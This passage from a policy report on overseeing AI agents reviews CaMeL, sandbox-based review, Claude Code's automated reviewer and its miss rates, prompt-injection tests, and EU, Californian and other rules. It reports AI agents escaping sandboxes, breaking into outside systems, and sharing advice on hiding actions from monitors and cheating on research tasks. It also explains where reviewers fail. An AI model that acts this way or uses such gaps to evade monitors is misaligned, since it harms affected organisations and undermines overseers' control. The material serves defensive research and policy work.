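The drawback is that the first model must plan without seeing the material. It can plan for possibilities it foresees, such as a missing quote, but it cannot plan a response to "do whatever this supplier needs", because the steps depend on the supplier's message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures both completed tasks and resistance to prompt injection. However, *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL on the same benchmark with five small, inexpensive models and found that the share of tasks completed varied widely from model to model.

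Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically cover a group of agents, even if each one uses CaMeL. One agent may correctly treat a piece of text as data and then include it in a request to another agent, which treats the whole request as instructions. They extended the design so that agents send each other instructions and data through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the extended version.

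The extended version reduced task completion, but the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones. This is evidence against the strong version of the trade-off. CaMeL protects only against planted instructions. The first model could still write a program that does more than the manager asked, and a false price in a quote would still appear in the summary.

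### Reversible actions and delays

If people can undo an action, they can let an agent attempt it and then judge the result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that applies this principle to coding agents. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the proposed command with the network switched off, and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if that model approves them. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

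They tested it on two sets of tasks. In the first, SABER, the obvious way to fulfil a request often causes harm. In the second, YoloFS-Ext, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys a file. Each task in the second set also has a version in which the same command is harmless.

| | No approval | Claude Code's auto mode | Caper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER: harmful outcome | 19.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
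| SABER: completed safely | 57.4% | 44.0% | 48.6% |
| YoloFS-Ext: harmful outcome | 71.6% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | 17.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% |
| YoloFS-Ext: harmless twins blocked | – | 3.9% | 1.0% |

On the second set, Caper reduced harm and increased task completion compared with no approval. On the first, it prevented about two-thirds of the harm, but the extra control also reduced the share of tasks the agents safely completed by nearly nine percentage points. The comparison with auto mode is not exact, because auto mode ran in its own harness. When Wu and colleagues put Caper into that harness, harm was still lower than with auto mode, at 10.0% on SABER and 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext.

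The review has to come before an action takes permanent effect. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the agent its changes afterwards and leaves it to undo them. On YoloFS-Ext, 35.3% of its runs still ended in harm. On SABER, it did slightly worse than having no approval. They attribute this to leaks that can't be undone, since nobody can recall a password once it has been sent. Caper has the same limit, because a snapshot restores only what is inside the sandbox. Caper also observes each command only once, and a program may behave differently the next time.

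The manager cannot place a steel order as an experiment, but she can delay it. If the company's mail server holds the assistant's overnight orders until eight in the morning, she can cancel any of them before a supplier sees it. She would lose offers that expire at midnight, and the delay wouldn't help if she didn't check the orders. Holding only orders above $1,000 would leave her fewer to check and let routine purchases go out at once.

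### Wider autonomy after a good record

An employer usually trusts a new buyer with larger orders after a period of good work, and could do the same with an agent, but the agent would need a long record. If it has made *n* purchases without a serious error, its manager can be about 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below 3/*n*. To be that confident of a rate below one in a thousand, she would need to see about 3,000 purchases without a serious error, which would take 150 working days at 20 purchases a day.

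The calculation depends on future work resembling past work. Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks, but on a smaller inbox with nothing important in it. A new version of the model also weakens the evidence, and the supplier may release one before the 150 days are over.

People may also grant an agent with a better record access that raises the total risk. Anthropic writes that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier. It says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing. Suppose the chance of a failure falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and people respond by granting access that raises the possible loss from $10,000 to $1 million. The average loss then rises from $100 to $1,000.

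### Automated review

Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise switch off all checks. The mode replaces approval prompts with a second model that evaluates the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit the current project without review, because reading changes nothing and users can reverse the edits. The second model reviews most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. It checks whether the user authorised the action, not just whether it would help with the user's goal.

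The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter, set to err towards blocking, looks at each action first. If it objects, the same model considers the action again with careful reasoning. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
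| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Here a designer has to choose between fewer interruptions and fewer missed overreaching actions. At these rates, the fast filter alone would wrongly block about 51 of 600 harmless actions in an hour, while both stages together would block two or three. But the full system misses more than twice as many overreaching actions. Its 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

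Anthropic has since reported better results. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval involved serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if a model graded it 7 or above out of 10, as with deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. But the comparison could mislead if the safety systems are more likely to flag one kind of session than the other, and it does not give the rate of harm across all sessions.

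Apollo Research tested the reviewer for two weeks by adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the successful attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks in the second test that Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This suggests that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen, although attacks built to defeat a reviewer are a poor guide to its miss rate in ordinary work.

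Trajectory Labs' prompt injection tests are weak evidence that Anthropic's automated reviewer prevents attacks. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, which uses the reviewer, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it. The difference was much larger in OpenAI's coding product Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in full-access mode and 5.83% of the time in the mode with automated review. This suggests that an automated reviewer helps most when the agent is easier to mislead.

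### When the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. Together they miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same actions. The value of a second check therefore depends both on how many dangerous actions it misses and on whether the first check misses the same ones.

Using a reviewer model from another developer does not guarantee that it will fail differently from the agent. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the agent was a GLM model and the reviewer in auto mode was an OpenAI model, yet harm occurred in 62.7% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks. Neither model could tell from the command alone what the tool would do. When Wu and colleagues gave their own reviewer the full conversation but no report of the command's effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Adding the report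 lowered these figures to 7.8% and 1.0%.

A reviewer can also fail because it checks for the wrong thing. Sanko and Tian tested two security scanners that look for malicious content in skills. With a language model's help, the better scanner found 46% of the lines that loosen human control, but most of the lines it flagged did not loosen control. When the researchers asked the same model directly whether a line gave people more or less control, it found 61% of these lines, and 71% of its flags were correct.

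More information can make a reviewer less independent. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action, and hides the documents the agent has read because they may contain planted instructions. As a result, the reviewer cannot always tell whether the agent found a detail in a reliable record or invented it. Caper's reviewer sees more of this material, with a warning not to follow instructions in it, but Wu and colleagues did not test the system against attackers who adapt to it.

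Reviewers may also find misbehaviour harder to detect in future. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

The purchasing manager can give a reviewer evidence that does not come from her assistant. Before an order goes out, ordinary software could compare the supplier's bank account with the one in the company's payment records, and the order quantity with what the factory used last year. These checks would catch a fraudulent invoice or a misplaced decimal point even if both models had accepted it, but they would not show whether the supplier was a good choice.

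## Laws, standards and proposals on access and autonomy

As of December 2026, most purchasing managers can decide whether to run checks like these. The EU has the broadest AI law, but its rules on human oversight do not apply yet. Governments' advice on what agents may access is mostly voluntary. The duties already in force apply mainly to developers of the most advanced models.

A law can regulate a model's capabilities, its access, or how people oversee it. For the purchasing assistant, a rule on capability would bind the company that trained the underlying model. A rule on access would limit the assistant's use of the mailbox, the web connection or the payment card. A rule on oversight would require that someone like the manager can understand the assistant's work and stop it.

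### Rules on capable models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are models at or near the forefront of capability whose failures could affect the whole EU market or society at large. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on seven criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), which include the model's size, training data and number of users. The criterion on test results covers the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. *Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, lists the same two factors.

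A model's tools and autonomy therefore help determine whether the extra duties cover it, but they do not lead to limits on the tools themselves. If the Commission designated a model partly because it could use a browser, customers could still connect it to one.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object to this focus on models and systems as separate products. They argue that an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, and that a model's developer cannot fully foresee those risks. In the purchasing office, the assistant that only drafted letters and the one that accepted offers overnight could use the same model, so this part of the Act would treat them alike. The extra duties would not apply to a model below the threshold, even if its user gave it permission to delete her whole inbox.

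The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) focuses more on access. It explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but developers who follow the Code are presumed to comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign.

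Under the Code, every developer of such a model must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Code treats a model's affordances, the level of human oversight and the model's ability to evade that oversight as possible sources of risk. Developers must test a model with the kinds of tools and supporting software it could have in use. For instance, they would have to test it on goals that take a long series of actions, as well as on single questions. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model's release.

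The Code gives much less detail on how to keep control of an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it describes no emergency stops or oversight protocols. It lists safeguards such as ways to identify agents, but leaves developers to choose and justify the measures they consider appropriate. There is a good argument for this flexibility. If the Code had required an approval prompt for every action in 2025, it would have committed developers to a check that performed badly in the experiment Anthropic published a year later.

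Flexible rules need regulators who can tell a good justification from a bad one. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units that also had many other tasks. METR, a private organisation that tests models almost exclusively for risks from agents, had 30 staff. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical roles at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AISI.

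### Duties to report incidents

The Code also requires signatories to report serious incidents involving their models. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

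Each period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be long after the incident. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that Claude had broken into an outside system in January. If that intrusion counted as a serious breach, the five-day period would have begun in August. Developers can report only what they know, so a reporting duty does not reveal incidents recorded in logs that nobody has searched.

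The Code reduces this problem by having signatories check police and media reports, social media posts and research papers as well as their own records. They must also help outsiders to report incidents. The chemistry teacher whose wiki filled up with agents' messages could have reported them this way, although he would have had to guess which developer to contact. Later reports on an incident must explain its causes, including any safeguards that failed, as well as any pattern of near misses that could be connected to it.

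California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

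Under SB 53, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe under the law is, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

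The agents that took over the German programming wiki injured nobody, so the loss-of-control category would not cover them. They exchanged advice on hiding their actions from human monitors, which comes closer to the deception category, but OpenAI could argue that cheating on research tasks did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. High thresholds like these spare officials thousands of reports about trivial matters, such as unapproved catering orders, but also exclude many smaller incidents that could warn of a larger one.

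SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are useful because the public cannot see what access a developer gives its own agents. But SB 53 does not restrict that access, and it places no duties on a manufacturer that only uses an assistant.

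### The first test of the EU's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million.

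The first cases concern the intrusions during cyber tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the first such requests in October without naming the companies. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Regulators are therefore asking about access under a law that selects models by capability.

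Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far.

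The exemption has a sensible purpose, because researchers often cannot know what a system will do until they test it. But if it covers tests in which an agent with its safeguards switched off breaks into outside organisations' computers, the Act will apply least where an agent has the fewest restraints. A narrower exemption could cover experiments inside a sealed environment and end once an agent reaches other people's computers.

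### Guidance on access

Official advice on permissions is more specific than the law, and more useful to the purchasing manager. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, issued such advice in July after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It recommends that organisations:

- give an agent only the permissions that its approved tasks need;
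- require a person's approval for sensitive or high-impact actions;
- monitor and log what the agent does, including its use of tools;
- isolate agents and control how they interact with other systems;
- keep the ability to interrupt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions.

The agency advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses and to increase autonomy only as their confidence grows and safeguards improve. It does not say how much evidence would justify each increase. The manager could start by letting the assistant renew small contracts, but she would have to decide whether 100 good renewals or 3,000 were enough to let it sign larger contracts. An advisory body cannot set one number for every use, but it could ask organisations to choose their own in advance, before the convenience of wider access influences the decision.

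Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, mainly for organisations that deploy agents. The framework says they should decide whether a task suits an agent, and limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy before the agent starts work. They should also make particular people responsible for the agent and choose when a person must approve an action, such as an irreversible payment. The framework warns that reviewers may come to trust an agent too much, and asks organisations to check that human oversight still works. Organisations should also test and monitor their agents, and tell users what the agents can do.

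The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), is a separate document on scientific priorities and states that it is not a policy document. Its companion report gives ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, a traceable identity for each agent and validation before deployment. The Consensus also recommends studying AI's effects on mental health through cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials. The Australian agency applies a similar idea to autonomy at work.

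Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This is a fair criticism of voluntary guidance, since the companies most likely to follow the Australian advice are those that already worry about their agents. A manufacturer that gives its assistant an unlimited payment card breaks no rule in either country's guidance, which contains only recommendations.

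Making the advice compulsory would close that gap but leave others. An agent can do harm within its permissions, for example by choosing a supplier that goes bankrupt. It may also have access that nobody meant to give it. Irregular intended its cyber tests to have no internet connection, so they would have appeared to satisfy a strict rule on access. Such a rule would have helped only if it also required someone to test the isolation.

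### The duty to provide for a human overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight. The European Commission's text requires that overseers be able to interpret, override and stop the system, and that its design help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

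The requirement is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the people whom a false match could harm most may lose the second check.

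None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, as the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
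| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

Even in 2028, Article 14 may not cover the purchasing assistant, because buying steel is not on the list of high-risk uses. Whether it does could depend on how the provider markets the assistant. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are foreseeable. An assistant sold for every kind of office work could therefore be high-risk because another customer might use it to screen job applicants.

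Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between the provider's duties and the deployer's. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and must specify suitable oversight measures. The deployer must assign competent people with enough training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks arise. But the general duty to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly require the deployer to set up complex oversight measures. If a provider recommended that a person approve every large payment, for example, it would be unclear whether a deployer who ignored this had broken the law.

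They also doubt that the required abilities are achievable for agents. An automatic kill switch needs a trigger specified in advance, and an agent in a new situation may do damage that no trigger covers. Reversal means returning to a safe earlier state, which is impossible after an irreversible action. This is a strong objection to treating a stop button as sufficient, but a weaker one to Article 14 as a whole, which lets providers match oversight to the risk. Providers could require human approval for irreversible actions and let the agent do everything else.

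Gardhouse and colleagues add that even where effective oversight is possible, it can be costly and can undermine an agent's "core value proposition" of working autonomously. They do not measure the cost. The point clearly holds if a manager must judge every action, but sandboxes and selective review can remove most of those decisions. How much value an agent loses therefore depends on what the law counts as effective oversight, and Article 14 leaves much of that open.

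### Two objections to mandatory human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that required or recommended human oversight of government algorithms, such as those that help officials decide on benefits or bail. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight described in these policies, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the official is blamed instead of the people who chose the algorithm.

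The same could happen in a company. A manufacturer might buy an AI assistant that often misreads contracts, and tell its auditors that the purchasing manager approves every order. If she approves a bad one, the record will show that she could have refused, but not that she had fifteen seconds to decide or that the company chose the assistant without testing it.

Green would move the burden from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead. His evidence comes from government systems that mostly advise officials, so it does not directly measure oversight of agents. But agents act faster and in more steps, which makes his doubts about reviewers more serious. His remedy would also be slow. A public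 review may be reasonable before a state automates benefit decisions, but it would be excessive for a factory that wants help ordering steel.

Anthropic also opposes rules that require a person to approve every action, but for a different reason. It argues that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that it is too early to prescribe a particular form of human involvement. It also wants developers to invest in monitoring agents after release, because tests before release cannot show how people will use them.

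The company sells agents and benefits if people can run them with fewer interruptions, so its advice is not neutral. Lawmakers should also be cautious about its data, because nearly half of the agent actions it studied were software work, which it acknowledges is unusually easy to supervise. A rule that suits programmers may not suit a hospital, where checking an agent's conclusion can take as much expertise as reaching it.

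Green and Anthropic agree that a person's presence does not prove that oversight works. When oversight fails, Green would stop an agency from using the system, while Anthropic would look for better ways to watch it. A regulator could use an idea from each by requiring evidence about results and leaving the method open. For example, a deployer might have to occasionally plant harmful actions among an agent's real ones, without letting them take effect, and report what share its reviewers or automated checks caught. Approval prompts would then be acceptable wherever people actually read them.

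### Identifiers and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) assesses three other measures that would let more people see what agents do. An agent identifier would show a website or another agent that it is dealing with an AI agent, and could link to information about the system and who is responsible for it. Real-time monitoring would flag suspicious behaviour while the agent is working. Activity logs would record its inputs and outputs so that people could investigate afterwards.

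If the agents had carried identifiers, the volunteers who maintained the German wiki could have blocked their edits as a group and complained to OpenAI directly, instead of deleting pages for weeks. A supplier could use an identifier to check that an assistant has authority to order forty tonnes of steel. Identifiers work less well against people who want to hide, since a fraudster can leave one out or copy someone else's. Websites could refuse important requests from agents without a verified identifier, but only if they could recognise agents that did not declare themselves.

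A model's developer may currently be unable to follow an agent's work. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably connect the separate requests that customers' agents send to its models into complete sessions. It may see one request to compare suppliers and another to write an order without knowing that they belong to the same task. If a law required only developers to keep logs, those logs would therefore miss much of what agents do. The deployer can see the whole task, so it would have to keep the log or attach a shared identifier to each request.

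Logs and identifiers also threaten privacy. A full record of the purchasing assistant's work would contain much of the manager's mailbox, and a collection of such records from thousands of companies would be a valuable target for thieves. Chan and colleagues discuss this danger and the risk of concentrating power in the companies that do the monitoring. The manufacturer could avoid some of the privacy risk by keeping the full log itself and giving the supplier only an identifier and a contact address. Investigators could request the rest after an incident.

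### Limits on autonomy

Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy describe what is left for the user to do. In the purchasing office they might look like this:

| Level | User's role | In the purchasing office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager directs the work and asks for help with particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the assistant share the planning and the work, and she can take over any part |
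| 3 | Consultant | The assistant leads, but asks for her knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | It works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a risky step, such as a payment |
| 5 | Observer | It does everything, and she can watch it and use an emergency stop |

One proposal is for autonomy certificates, in which an independent body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical design and environment. Testers could find this level by measuring how little help the agent needs from a user to do a task accurately enough. The same model might be certified at level 5 for sorting price lists but level 3 for negotiating contracts. A certificate would take account of the model, its access and its user together, which the EU's separate rules mostly fail to do.

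Certificates would be hard to keep up to date. An agent with 20 optional tools can run with about a million (2²⁰) different sets of them, and no tester could examine them all. A certificate could instead cover the widest access allowed, but this might hold an agent with a few harmless tools to the limits of a much more dangerous one. A level also describes the user's role, not how well the user performs it, so a level 4 agent whose user approves everything is level 5 in practice.

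In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as they give up more control. They accept that less autonomous agents can be worth their risks, but oppose developing agents that can write and run their own code beyond the limits set for them, because such agents could override human control.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument is a good reason to demand more safeguards at each step, but it does not by itself show where to stop. A coding agent that works all night in a sealed sandbox has a lot of freedom but little access, and may be safer than an assistant that asks a few questions before sending a company's money abroad. The proposal therefore depends heavily on what counts as a limit. If a sandbox counts, many current coding agents are not fully autonomous in their sense. An agent that can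 break out of its sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face, may have become fully autonomous without anyone deciding to build one.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes that people avoid building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems with one or two of these properties would be allowed, such as a very capable chess program that can only play chess, or a driverless car that acts on its own but can only drive. He recommends enforcing this limit with caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and with much stricter liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties.

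This would allow most of the services Drexler described, and scientific tools that can far exceed human ability in one field. But while generality and intelligence belong largely to the model, a customer can add autonomy later, as with the scaffolding that could turn LawZero's Predictor into an agent. Aguirre's caps on computing power address this by limiting the model itself. They would also prevent some safe uses of the model, since the law would have to restrict a system because of what someone might later turn it into.

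In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The bill has not become law.

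A ban on superintelligence avoids having to write rules for a system that nobody could control once it existed, but the law would have to define what is banned. A ban that applies only after clear proof of superintelligence may come too late, while one based on early signs such as long-range planning or independent action will also cover agents that people can still confine and switch off. A US ban would not bind developers in other countries, so its supporters would need an international agreement to remove the competitive pressure that Armstrong and colleagues describe.
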